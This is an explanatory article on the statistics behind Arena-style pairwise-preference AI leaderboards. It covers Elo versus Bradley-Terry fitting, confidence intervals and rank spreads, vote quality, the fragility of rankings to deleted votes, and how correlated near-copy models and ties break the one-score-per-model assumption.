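# Noise, selection and style effects in pairwise-preference AI leaderboards

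## How blind votes become a rating

A pairwise-preference leaderboard ranks AI models by having people pick the better of two replies to the same prompt without knowing which models wrote them. A statistical procedure then turns many thousands of these choices into one rating per model. The best-known such leaderboard is Arena, which students and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened as Chatbot Arena in spring 2023. After the site's first week, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) ranked nine open models using 4,700 votes. Vicuna-13B, from the organisers' own research collective, LMSYS, came first.

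Chatbot Arena outgrew the LMSYS collective and moved to its own site in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). It became known as LMArena, later became a company, and shortened its name to Arena in early 2026. On 21 August 2026, its main text board had more than 7.9 million votes and 394 models, according to the Iranian agency Mehr News. By 22 November, Arena (2026) listed 9,241,799 votes and 427 models.

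### From a prompt to a counted vote

Ratings are built from battles, in which a user types a prompt, two models drawn by the platform answer it side by side, and the user votes. The platform's own paper, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), describes a version with four choices: the first answer is better, the second is better, "tie", or "both are bad". Undecided users can keep chatting with both models before voting, though few do; conversations in the paper's data averaged 1.3 turns. After the vote the site reveals the models' names and, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), draws new models for the next prompt. Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes from the anonymous stage count.

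Arena does not count every vote. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records filters that remove battles in which an answer revealed its model's identity, votes from users with statistically anomalous habits, and image requests made on the text board. Since 12 May 2026 Arena has also turned a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models and counted the votes. In these battles voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena estimates both advantages as part of the fit and removes them from the scores. A new model appears on the board only once it has enough votes for a stable rating. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) puts this at 1,000 or more.

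### Elo and the order of battles

The first boards used Elo ratings, the system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Every player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. For models A and B with ratings R_A and R_B,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After each battle the system moves both ratings toward the result. If E_A is the score that the formula expected of A, and S_A is the score A actually made (1 for a win, ½ for a tie, 0 for a loss), then A's new rating is

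R_A + K × (S_A − E_A),

and B loses whatever A gains. The constant K sets how far a single battle can move a rating.

An Elo rating is updated after each battle, so it depends on the order in which the battles arrive. Suppose A and B both start at 1,000, K is 32, and each model wins one of two battles. If A's win comes first, A rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. The formula then gives A a 54.6% chance of winning the second battle, so A loses 17.5 points when B wins, and finishes at 998.5 to B's 1,001.5. If B's win comes first, A finishes ahead by the same three points.

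Giving recent games more weight makes sense in chess because players improve and decline, but a language model with frozen weights does neither. This was one of LMSYS's two main arguments for giving up Elo, which it announced in *Chatbot Arena*, an update of December 2023. The other was that Arena has the complete record of battles in one place, so it doesn't need a rule that players around the world can apply one game at a time. LMSYS had first tried to find a value of K that kept the ratings steady and still let new models climb quickly. Then it replayed the battles in 1,000 random orders and drew its scores from the results. The shuffling steadied the scores but produced error margins that were too wide, because they still reflected fluctuations in the running ratings.

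### Fitting all the votes at once

The replacement was the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It keeps the formula for the probability of winning but drops the running update. Each model gets one fixed strength, and a computer finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. All votes enter together, so their order does not matter, and the two votes above give A and B equal strengths. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

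A model's Arena score is its Bradley-Terry strength on an Elo-style scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Chiang and colleagues write strengths in natural logarithms, which are converted to Arena points by multiplying by 400/ln 10 (about 174) and adding a constant. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* uses a multiplier of 400 and a constant of 1,000, and calls the step "a purely cosmetic transformation".

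To illustrate the fit, suppose models A, B and C play 60 battles in each pairing. A beats B 40 to 20, B beats C 40 to 20, and A beats C 45 to 15.

Odds of two to one correspond to a gap of 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120 points. The first two results alone therefore put A about 120 points above B, B about 120 above C, and A about 241 above C. At that gap, the formula gives A odds of four to one against C, or 48 wins in 60. A leaderboard can use the same method to compare models that were never paired. In this example, A and C were paired, and A won 45 times. No three strengths reproduce all three results, so the fitted strengths can only approximate them.

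The compromise obeys a simple rule: each model's expected number of wins must equal its actual number. A won 85 of its 120 battles, B 60 and C 35. Because A's results against B mirror B's against C, B lies exactly halfway between the others. Write x for the odds of A against B. The odds of B against C are then also x, and those of A against C are x². A's wins come out right when

60 × x/(1 + x) + 60 × x²/(1 + x²) = 85.

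Setting x = 2 gives 88 wins, x = 1.8 gives 84.4, and x = 1.83 gives 85.0. The gap between neighbours is therefore 400 × log₁₀ 1.83, or 105 points.

| Pairing | Actual wins of the stronger model (of 60) | Fitted gap in points | Fitted wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 40 | 105 | 38.8 |
| B against C | 40 | 105 | 38.8 |
| A against C | 45 | 210 | 46.2 |

Arena's fit does the same with hundreds of models and millions of votes, and it includes the extra terms for biases such as favoring the left-hand answer.

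### What a gap means, and why there is no natural zero

By the formula, a model with a 100-point lead should take 64% of the votes against the weaker model, and one with a 20-point lead about 53%. Conversely, if a model takes a share p of the votes against another, its lead is 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) points, so 60% of the votes gives a lead of 70 points and 75% gives a lead of 191. Near an even split, each percentage point of the vote corresponds to about seven Arena points.

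Scores at the top of the board are close together. On 22 November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. If the scores are right, users who see both will prefer Carbon 51 times in 100. The top fifteen entries are within 34 points of each other, and the fifteenth should win 45 battles in 100 against the leader. Whether gaps this small exceed the random error in the scores depends on the number of votes.

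"Share of the votes" here means wins plus half the ties, and ties are common. Arena also computes the text board without them. In a late-2026 version, that left the leader with 3,309 of its 4,273 votes, so more than a fifth of its battles had no winner. Its score rose from 1,526 to 1,550. Counting ties as half-wins pulls every result toward 50% and squeezes the scores together.

The formula contains only the difference R_B − R_A, so adding 500 points to every model's rating leaves every prediction unchanged. The votes therefore determine the gaps between models but not where the whole set lies on the scale. That is usually settled by fixing the rating of one model, called the anchor model. In the example, anchoring C at 1,000 gives A 1,210 and B 1,105, while anchoring B at 1,200 gives A 1,305 and C 1,095, which fits the votes equally well.

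A leaderboard score means little on its own. In LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a post that released the leaderboard's code publicly, a short demonstration on published votes gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 1,124. On the live board of late 2026, the same model had about 1,445. The gap of about 320 points doesn't show that the model improved, because the two fits put their zero in different places. For the same reason, a new anchor value can raise or lower every score on a leaderboard even though the models stay the same.

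### What the fit takes for granted

The first assumption is that a model's strength is the same for every prompt, voter and opponent. If A writes better poems and B better code, the fit averages over the difference. The assumption also requires each name to stand for one unchanging model, which is not always true when a company serves the model from its own computers. Until December 2023, Arena pooled the votes for the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When LMSYS separated them, the March version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152. LMSYS did not claim to know why. Users may really have preferred the older version, but the voters and their prompts might also have changed over the summer, and the March version had left the site before many newer opponents arrived.

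A second assumption concerns which battles take place. In the three-model example, suppose A and C had met 600 times instead of 60, with A still winning three-quarters of those battles and nothing else changed. The fit would give more weight to the A–C results, and A's lead over C would shrink from 210 points to 194, even though voters' preferences were the same.

This problem arises in practice because Arena draws new and leading models more often. Arena corrects for this by weighting each battle by the inverse of the probability of drawing that pair. The 600 battles then count for no more than 60, and the gap returns to 210. Arena states in its policy that with this reweighting the scores "remain unbiased" however it sets the sampling. That is fair for the choice of opponents, but the weights do not correct for who visits the site or what they ask, both of which change. Arena reports that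 the battles it has taken from ordinary chats since May 2026 have longer and harder prompts, and more of them involve coding.

Third, a chain of battles must link every model to every other. If A, B and C had played only among themselves, and D and E only against each other, the votes would determine the rating gaps within each group but not between the groups. Arena's board depends heavily on such chains because Arena regularly retires old models from battles. In November 2026, StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, last of the nine models in May 2023, was still last of 427, and Vicuna-13B, the first leader, was 393rd. The gap between the models of 2023 and those of 2026 rests on a long line of intermediate opponents, and an error at any link carries over to every comparison that depends on it.

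### Other boards, and a plot with steps in it

Arena now runs many boards besides the text one. Mehr News counted more than 603,000 votes in August on the web development board, where models build working pages, and 1.18 million votes and 146 models on the vision board, where prompts include images. Within the text board, coding and several occupations have their own rankings; the one for software and IT services held 3.1 million votes in November. Arena fits each ranking separately, so scores from different rankings are not comparable. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led both the text board and the vision board in August, with scores of 1,508 and 1,315, but the gap is not evidence that it handles text better than images. Arena's newer board for agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools, relies mostly on behaviour such as retries and corrections, so its figures are not ratings in the sense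 used in this section.

Other organisations run similar platforms. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, publishes SEAL Showdown. A version from the time of GPT-5.2 ranked 26 models, each with between 7,400 and 23,900 votes. The French government's Compar:IA collects blind comparisons mainly from French speakers.

People often use Arena's text board to follow AI progress over time. The simplest method is to plot the highest score at each date, called the frontier series. It stays flat while one model leads and steps up when a stronger one arrives. Between 21 August and 22 November 2026, it rose 19 points, from 1,508 to 1,527. Over the same period, the August leader's own score fell from 1,508 to 1,504, because Arena refits the scores as new votes come in, which can shift every model's score slightly.

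The volatility of a rating series is the standard deviation of its changes over a stated period. For example, a frontier series might stay flat for two months, gain 12 points in the third, stay flat for two more and gain 18 in the sixth. Its monthly volatility would be about 8 points, even though it never fell and may contain no error. Its quarterly volatility would be about 4 points, so a volatility figure means little without its period.

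A jump is a change larger than a stated threshold, which is set to exclude ordinary changes. The imaginary series has two jumps if the threshold is 10 points a month, but none if it is three standard deviations above the average change.

Neither definition specifies causes. The frontier series rises when a company releases a better model, but it can also rise when a model has a lucky run of votes or Arena changes how it computes scores. Someone who plots the top score since 2023 sees all these increases on one line and wants to know which are progress.

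## Random error from a limited number of votes

A lucky run of votes can raise a model's place on the leaderboard without making the model any better, and it is the easiest such effect to measure. An Arena score is an estimate from a sample of votes. With different visitors and prompts in the same month, the same model would have scored a little higher or lower, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation.

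### The standard error of a score

The simplest case is a model that fights n battles, with no ties, against opponents of known strength equal to its own. Each vote is then a coin toss. The model wins about half of them, and its share of wins has a standard error of

√(½ × ½ / n) = 1/(2√n).

Scores depend on the log-odds of winning, ln(p/(1 − p)), and not directly on the share p. Near an even split the log-odds change four times as fast as the share, so their standard error is 4 × 1/(2√n) = 2/√n. Multiplying by the conversion factor of about 174 gives it in Arena points:

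standard error ≈ 347/√n, and 95% interval ≈ ±681/√n.

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so 1,000 votes give ±22 points and 4,000 give ±11. A new model with Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes has an interval about 43 points wide, while the top fifteen models in November 2026 fell within a 34-point range.

On 12 October 2026 the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reprinted Arena's text leaderboard with its scores, intervals and vote counts, which can be used as a check.

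| Model | Votes | ±681/√n | With 23% ties | Arena's interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 4,069 | 10.7 | 9.4 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4,892 | 9.7 | 8.6 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6,272 | 8.6 | 7.6 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13,063 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31,437 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (high setting) | 65,192 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high setting) | 79,415 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3 |

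The formula is never off by more than two points, but its intervals are sometimes too wide and sometimes too narrow. They are slightly too wide for models with few votes, probably because of ties. A tie counts as half a win, which is exactly the expected score in an even match, so it adds no scatter. If a fraction t of battles end in ties, the interval's width is multiplied by √(1 − t). About 23% of the leader's battles on the November board had no winner, which makes the interval 12% narrower and reduces Argon's from 9.7 to 8.6. On the coding board, where Argon had only 1,233 votes, the same correction gives ±17, which matches the interval Arena reported.

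For models with many votes, the real intervals are wider than the formula predicts, for several reasons. The opponents' strengths are estimated, and an error in an opponent's score carries over to the model that played it. More votes for the model don't remove that error, which may be why the gap appears at high vote counts. Lopsided battles also carry less information than even ones. The general standard error in log-odds is 1/√(n × p(1 − p)), so it is 1.74 times as large against opponents that a model beats ten times in eleven as it is against equals. Finally, Arena's reweighting gives a lot of weight to a small number of battles between rarely drawn pairs. Arena acknowledges that this raises the variance of the scores and widens the intervals.

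### Testing a gap between two models

On the October board Gemini 4 Argon led with 1525 ±9, and Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 1507 ±8. The question is whether a gap of 18 points could be luck. When two estimates have independent errors, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, so the margins combine as

√(9² + 8²) ≈ 12.

The gap is 18 ±12 points, a range of 6 to 30. It is 2.9 times its standard error, and two equally good models would produce a gap that large about once in 300 comparisons. Argon's lead was very probably real but small, equivalent to winning 51% to 54% of the votes in a direct match. Errors that both scores share, such as a mistake in the rating of a common opponent, partly cancel in the difference, so the margin of 12 is, if anything, slightly too wide.

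A gap of 12 points is enough to declare a winner between these two models. The common rule of calling models tied whenever their intervals overlap would require 17. That rule is conservative, but it misses some differences that the votes do establish.

The next gap down is another matter. Opus 5.5 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 3 points with a margin of 8.5, which is no evidence of anything. By the simple formula, the margin on a gap between two models with n votes each equals the gap g when

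n = 2 × (681/g)².

The 95% margin of error on the gap between two models falls to 20 points at about 2,300 votes for each model, 10 points at 9,300, and 3 points at 103,000. If the true gap equals the margin, the measured gap will exceed the margin only half the time, because it is as likely to fall below the true gap as above it.

The calculations above apply to a pair of models that the reader picked before looking at the scores. With 427 models on the board, about 21 of the separate 95% intervals should miss the true value by chance alone. In the platform's 2024 paper, LMSYS therefore also published wider intervals, which have a 95% probability of all containing their true values at once. A ranking strictly needs these wider intervals, because a model's rank depends on every other model's score, but they are more cautious than most readers want.

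### From resampling to a formula

Arena originally computed its error bars with the bootstrap, which treats the collected votes as a stand-in for all the votes that might have been cast. According to Clayton's *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations*, the code drew a random sample of battles with replacement, so some votes appeared more than once and others not at all. It fitted the Bradley-Terry model to that sample and repeated the process 100 times. The median of the 100 results became the score, and their spread gave the error bars. This took 19 minutes on 1.7 million votes, until Clayton rewrote the code to run in 8 seconds.

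Clayton's rewrite also shows that the bootstrap has to draw each vote separately, as if it were independent of the others. Most battles are duplicates for the fit (the same two models with the same result), so he tried resampling the list of distinct results instead of individual votes. This was fast but gave very different answers, because each draw included or left out all copies of a result together.

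The alternative is a closed formula that needs only one fit. The textbook version derives the standard error from how sharply the fit worsens as a score moves away from its best value, and it is correct only if the Bradley-Terry model is true. LMSYS preferred a "sandwich" formula, which combines that sharpness with the scatter of the actual votes around their predictions. It stays valid in large samples even when the model is only an approximation, as it is for real votes. LMSYS tested its intervals on votes simulated from made-up strengths. The intervals contained the true strengths about as often as they should, whatever the number of models, though they grew wider as more models were added. The simulated votes followed the model and were independent, so the test checked the calculation but not whether real users vote that way.

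Arena's current public code, Arena-Rank, replaces the bootstrap with a closed formula. In LMArena's accompanying demonstration, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a variance of 10.85, so its standard error is the square root, 3.29, and its interval is 1.96 times that, or ±6.5. An early preview of the same model has a variance of 65.7 and an interval of ±15.9. Arena also says that two submissions of an identical model score within their intervals.

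### Raw rank and rank spread

A score with an interval does not translate neatly into a rank. Since November 2025 the board has shown two figures for each model. The raw rank is simply the model's place when all scores are sorted, with no ties. The rank spread is the range of places that the intervals allow. As LMArena defines them,

- the best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval;
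- the worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this one.

Opus 5.5 ranked second by raw score on the October board, but that rank was not very informative because the model's interval ran from 1499 to 1515. Only Argon's interval, which started at 1516, lay wholly above it, so the best rank for Opus 5.5 was second. Seven models with lower scores had intervals reaching above 1499. Together with Argon, eight models could have ranked above Opus 5.5, so its worst rank was ninth or lower.

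Before the change, Arena published only the best rank, so a model could lose places by collecting more votes even if its score stayed the same. A hypothetical new model with 1,000 votes and a score of 1490 ±20 would have ranked second, because only Argon's interval lay above 1510. The standard version of Claude Opus 4.7 had a higher score, 1494, but with 66,315 votes its interval was only ±4. It would have ranked fifth, because four models' intervals lay above 1498.

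LMArena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. Like the overlap shortcut, this rule is conservative, so a tie means only that LMArena has not separated the two models, which may still differ in strength.

### Crowd votes and expert votes

The calculation of a confidence interval treats every vote as valid. In 2024 LMSYS checked the quality of the votes using a random sample of 160 battles between OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models, Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Berkeley graduate students, acting as experts, judged the same answers again without knowing which models had written them. They looked up the facts and took three to five minutes per judgement. The crowd agreed with individual experts in 73% to 83% of battles, while the two experts agreed with each other in 90% of the Llama battles and 79% of the GPT-3.5 battles. LMSYS attributed most of the difference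 to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, and concluded that the votes were of decent quality.

Raw agreement rates between the crowd and the experts overstate how reliable the crowd's votes are, because GPT-4 Turbo won most of these battles and two people can agree often just by favouring the usual winner. Against Llama, the crowd gave GPT-4 Turbo 81% of the votes and the first expert gave it 89%. Leaving ties aside, two voters with those habits and no shared sense of which particular answers were better would still agree about 75% of the time, and the actual figure was 73%. Agreement with the second expert was clearly above this kind of baseline, especially in the GPT-3.5 battles (83%, against a baseline of 71%), so the crowd did share some sense of which answers were better.

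Win rates matter more for reading a leaderboard. On Arena's scale, the crowd's 81% against Llama is a lead of 254 points, while the two experts' votes imply leads of 370 and 329. Against GPT-3.5, the crowd's lead was 203 points and the experts' were 269 and 370. With so few battles, each figure is rough, but the experts' lead is larger than the crowd's in all four comparisons. It should be, because a careless vote is close to a coin toss, and coin tosses pull every result toward an even split. This kind of noise shrinks the measured gaps between models as well as making them less certain, and more votes from the same crowd would only measure the smaller gap more precisely.

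### What the interval leaves out

The formula assumes that all n votes are independent. By January 2024, Arena had 243,000 votes from about 90,000 users, or 2.7 each on average. Votes from one person reflect that person's tastes, and votes from one sitting may also share a topic. If every two votes in a group of m have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. With a correlation of 0.1, the average of 50 votes is about as precise as the average of eight independent votes.

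Arena's random pairing reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A user who casts fifty votes spreads them over many models, so that user's taste has little effect on any one score. But LMSYS saw voting spike whenever it added a model or updated the board, so a new model's first few thousand votes may come largely from people who came for that release. Neither bootstrapping single votes nor the usual closed-form formula accounts for this. Accounting for it would mean resampling whole users or whole days.

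More votes do not reduce bias. LMSYS expected the users of its chat interface to be mostly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the newest models. Suppose these users favour a model by 10 points more than the public would. Eighty thousand votes would estimate their preference to within ±3 points, but the public's preference would lie well outside that interval. The interval covers only how far the score might move if similar people voted again in the same way.

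Votes may also be careless or dishonest. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Zhao, Rush and Goyal replaced 10% of votes with random ones, moving two models by up to five ranks. Min and colleagues changed the top of the leaderboard by adding a few hundred rigged votes to 1.7 million.

### Removing two votes

Huang and colleagues asked whether deleting a very small number of votes, chosen to have the largest effect on the ranking, would change the top of a leaderboard. They did not alter or add any votes.

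Trying every deletion is hopeless. Their Arena data held 57,477 votes from the site's early period, which makes 1.65 billion possible pairs of votes alone, each requiring a new fit. They used a shortcut from statistics called the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation. It works on one pair of models at a time, beginning with the pair whose scores are closest:

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes.
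2. For each vote, estimate from that single fit how much the gap between the two models would change without it. A vote has more influence the more it surprised the model, so a favourite's loss to a weak opponent matters most.
3. Delete the votes that do most to hold the gap open, up to a set limit.
4. Refit on what remains and see whether the order has changed.

Every reported reversal is exact because the last step is an actual refit. The search may still miss a small set of votes that would cause a reversal, because several votes can matter jointly even when none looks important alone.

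| Data | Judge | Battles | Deletions that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | Users | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Match results | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Arena, text | AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Arena, vision | Users | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | Users | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Arena, search | Users | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
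| MT-bench | AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | Match results | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Mostly graduate students | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

On the text board, deleting two votes made two preview versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. Both votes were upsets. One user had asked how to package Python classes and preferred Vicuna-13B's answer, and another had asked for C++ projects to put on a CV and preferred the answer from StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a small open model. Deleting three votes swapped the fifth and sixth models, and deleting just one changed the top ten.

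Huang and colleagues ranked the models by their bootstrap intervals, so that statistically indistinguishable models shared a place. This made the ranking somewhat more robust, but deleting 29 votes was still enough to change which models shared first place on the text board.

The most robust of the AI leaderboards was MT-bench, a set of 80 written questions on which only six models competed. Huang and colleagues suggest that this was because of its expert judges and carefully designed questions. The expert judges can't fully explain it, because the version with an AI judge was also robust. A ranking can also be fragile without careless users, since basketball has none and its top place was about as easy to overturn as Arena's.

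The narrow margin at the top explains more. When Huang and colleagues removed every battle involving the second-placed model, unseating the leader took 38 deleted votes instead of two. With the second to fifth models removed, it took 63. They also deleted a random 1% of the votes 100 times. The leader stayed first in 77 runs on the text board and in all 100 on every other data set. Randomly deleting 1% of votes shifts a gap by about a tenth of its standard error, so a gap that reverses in 23 of 100 runs must be roughly 0.07 standard errors. The two GPT-4 previews were effectively tied. Readers could already see this by comparing the models' confidence intervals, so the finding that two votes decided their order adds little.

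The percentages in the table are also tiny partly because the dataset is large. For a model with n battles against equally strong opponents, deleting one win lowers its score by about 347/n points. The standard error is 347/√n, so deleting √n wins moves the score by one standard error. That is 100 deletions, or 1% of the votes, when n is 10,000, and 0.1% when n is a million. The more votes a leaderboard has, the smaller the share of them that separates neighbouring models, even when the votes are sound.

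In October 2026, Argon had a statistically solid lead over Opus 5.5 of nearly three standard errors. Each of Argon's wins was worth about 0.07 points, so deleting some 250 of them would have erased the lead. That is 5% of Argon's battles, but only about 0.003% of the eight to nine million votes on the board, the same share as in the study's most fragile case. The share of all votes that would have to be deleted is a very weak indicator of whether a lead is real, because most of those votes concern other models. The gap divided by its standard error is a much better indicator.

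## Where one score per model misdescribes the votes

Arena calculates its error margins on the assumption that one score per model correctly describes the votes. That assumption is weakest for comparisons between closely related models, such as a new version and the one it replaces.

### The product rule

In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that one AI model beats another depend only on their two scores, so odds multiply along a chain. In the earlier three-model example, A beat B two to one and B beat C two to one, so A should have beaten C four to one.

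This product rule comes from the choice axiom that R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. The axiom holds that the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on what other options are available. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) explains that the product rule takes the place of the full axiom when people choose between two options, as on Arena.

In the example, A won three fewer votes against C than the rule requires. That difference is about one standard error, so it could be due to chance. Showing that the rule fails systematically takes far more votes and some idea of where it is likely to fail.

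### Why near-copies should break it

In 1960, Gérard Debreu showed choice theorists where one score per option can fail. He objected to Luce's axiom with the example of two recordings of the same piece of music. A listener choosing between them compares only the performances, so the slightly better one wins most of the time. If the recordings are of different music, the choice is largely a matter of taste, and a slightly better performance matters little.

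The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* describe a rule, published by Frank Restle in 1962, that quantifies this idea. Each option is a set of features that have values, and only the features that the two options don't share affect the choice. Suppose a new model version has features worth 100 to a voter, the old version has features worth 90, and the features they share are worth 80. Luce's axiom compares the totals, 100 to 90, and gives the new version 53% of the votes. Restle's rule compares the values of the unshared features, 20 to 10, and gives it 67%. Against a model also worth 90 that shares no features with the new version, both rules give the new version 53%.

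Louis Thurstone's older theory, from 1927, leads to the same result by different reasoning. It treats an answer's appeal as the model's strength plus a random part that varies with the prompt and the voter. Two versions of one model share many quirks, so their random parts tend to rise and fall together and largely cancel when a voter compares them. If their random parts have a correlation of ρ and those of unrelated models are uncorrelated, the stronger version's lead counts for 1/√(1 − ρ) times as much as the same lead between unrelated models. A correlation of 0.47 gives a factor of 1.37.

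Near-copies are hard to tell apart, so voters might instead choose between them almost at random, which would push the results toward 50%.

### Testing the rule on 1.8 million votes

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested these predictions on 1,799,991 Arena votes for 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at any votes, they labelled each pair of models as two versions of one model, two sizes from one generation, two generations from one company, or unrelated. They then fitted the Bradley-Terry model with one addition, a multiplier k on the gap between the scores:

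ln(odds of A over B) = k × (score of A − score of B).

Unrelated pairs have k = 1. When k is above 1, votes between the two models are more lopsided than their scores imply. With k = 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and one of 70% becomes 76%.

| Relation | Example | Pairs | k, ties dropped (95% interval) | k, ties as half-wins | k in 2025 votes, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
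| Versions of one model | GPT-4 of March and June 2023 | 17 | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes in one generation | Llama 3 8B and 70B | 49 | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Generations from one company | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo | 119 | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.06 | 1.17 |

The multiplier is larger for more closely related models, as the theory predicts. The Llama 3 pair shows the effect without the need to fit a multiplier. The 70B model won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the 8B model, but the two models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. These percentages correspond to gaps of 105 and 73 points on Arena's scale. The standard error of the first percentage is about half a point, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

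Timing is a more serious rival explanation, because Arena shows new models very often at launch, often against their predecessors, while the mix of voters may be changing. Bakshi and colleagues therefore gave every model a separate score for each week, which left the multipliers at 1.36, 1.23 and 1.13. Dropping each model's first four weeks raised the version multiplier to 1.64. Unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, so launching at about the same time doesn't produce the effect by itself. Differences in the prompts related models received didn't explain it either.

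The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The 17 version pairs come from only 12 model families. In the 2025 data, which had 135,634 votes on 53 newer models, the three multipliers together differed from 1 (p = 0.004), but the evidence for each one alone was weak. The votes also varied more than independent coin tosses would, with 1.71 times the expected variance in the older data. Allowing for this weakened the statistical evidence, but it remained very strong.

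The cause is also unsettled. Pairs whose answers had similar wording showed larger multipliers, which fits with voters judging the remaining differences. But voters may also differ in how much they like traits that a whole model family shares, and Arena's votes are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

Arena's votes can't test the full axiom either, because Arena never shows three answers together. Bakshi and colleagues did so with four AI judges and 200 prompts. When they added a near-copy of one answer to a choice between two, the copy took votes mostly from the original. Adding the copy raised the odds of the other answer over the original by about 10%, compared with adding an unrelated answer of similar strength. Within single prompts the rise was only about 3%, and the interval included zero, so part of the effect may come from related models doing well and badly on the same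 prompts. Arena's scores also average over prompts, which makes the pooled 10% figure more relevant to a leaderboard.

### What to do with a tie

The multipliers in the table depend on how ties are counted. Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model. This keeps every battle in the fit but loses some information, because a pair that always ties looks the same as a pair that splits its battles evenly.

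Two older models give ties a probability of their own. In the Rao-Kupper model of 1967, a tie occurs when the difference that a voter perceives falls below a threshold. The Davidson model of 1970 divides the probability of the three results in the proportions

A wins : tie : B wins = π_A : ν√(π_A π_B) : π_B,

where π is a model's strength expressed as odds and ν sets how common ties are. In both models, ties become rarer as the gap widens.

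If ν is 0.6, two equal models tie in 23% of their battles. If A leads B by 100 points, the Davidson formula then gives A 50% wins, 22% ties and 28% losses. Under Arena's half-win rule, A's share is 61%, which corresponds to a lead of only 77 points.

Bakshi and colleagues found that related models tie more often, with ties in 44% of votes between versions, 43% between sizes and 35% between unrelated models. Voters either called near-copies equal or chose between them clearly. The extra ties pull the results of related pairs toward 50%, which probably explains much of the drop in the version multiplier from 1.37 to 1.19 under Arena's rule. The version effect is the most sensitive of the three to how ties are handled. The Davidson model gave a multiplier of 1.21 with every tie included and 1.43 with only plain ties.

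### Fitting ties and correlations together

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) accounts for both problems in one statistical model, fitted to about 1.37 million Arena votes, of which 20.4% were ties. The original Rao-Kupper and Davidson models use a single tie parameter for all pairs, although some pairs tie much more often than others. The data contain too many pairs (3,455) to estimate a separate parameter for each one well, so the paper gives each chatbot a few tie parameters and combines those of the two chatbots in a pair to get the pair's value.

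The framework also uses Thurstone's idea of correlated random parts. The fit divides each score gap by the estimated spread of the difference between the two models. A smaller spread makes a pair more decisive, so the framework can represent the same effect as the multiplier k. It has no information about model families, so it has to estimate which pairs have a small spread from the votes alone.

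They compared 30 versions of the framework by how far the predicted numbers of wins, losses and ties for each pair were from the actual numbers. They first measured this error on the votes used for fitting, then refitted on 90% of the votes and measured it on the remaining 10%. The two columns cover different numbers of votes, so errors can only be compared within a column.

| Rao-Kupper model with | Parameters | Error on fitted votes | Error on held-out votes |
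|---|---|---|---|
| One tie parameter | 130 | 77.3 | 52.8 |
| 10 tie parameters per model | 1,419 | 30.9 | 32.7 |
| 10 tie parameters per model, and correlations | 1,935 | 21.1 | 32.0 |
| 20 tie parameters per model | 2,709 | 28.8 | 53.0 |
| 20 tie parameters per model, and correlations | 3,225 | 17.9 | 55.8 |

The richer treatment of ties, with 10 tie parameters, reduced the held-out error by more than a third, but doubling the number of tie parameters erased the gain. The largest model fitted the known votes best but predicted new ones worse than the original 130-parameter model. The gain at 10 tie parameters also depends on the measure. Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares predicted with observed probabilities, showed no improvement on held-out votes, at 3.17 against 3.16 for the original.

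Correlations added much less. In the Bradley-Terry model with ties as half-wins, they cut the error on fitted votes from 29.7 to 17.4 but the held-out error only from 27.4 to 27.1. Ameli and colleagues claim that their tie model reduces errors in fitting ties by two orders of magnitude, but the held-out gains are far smaller.

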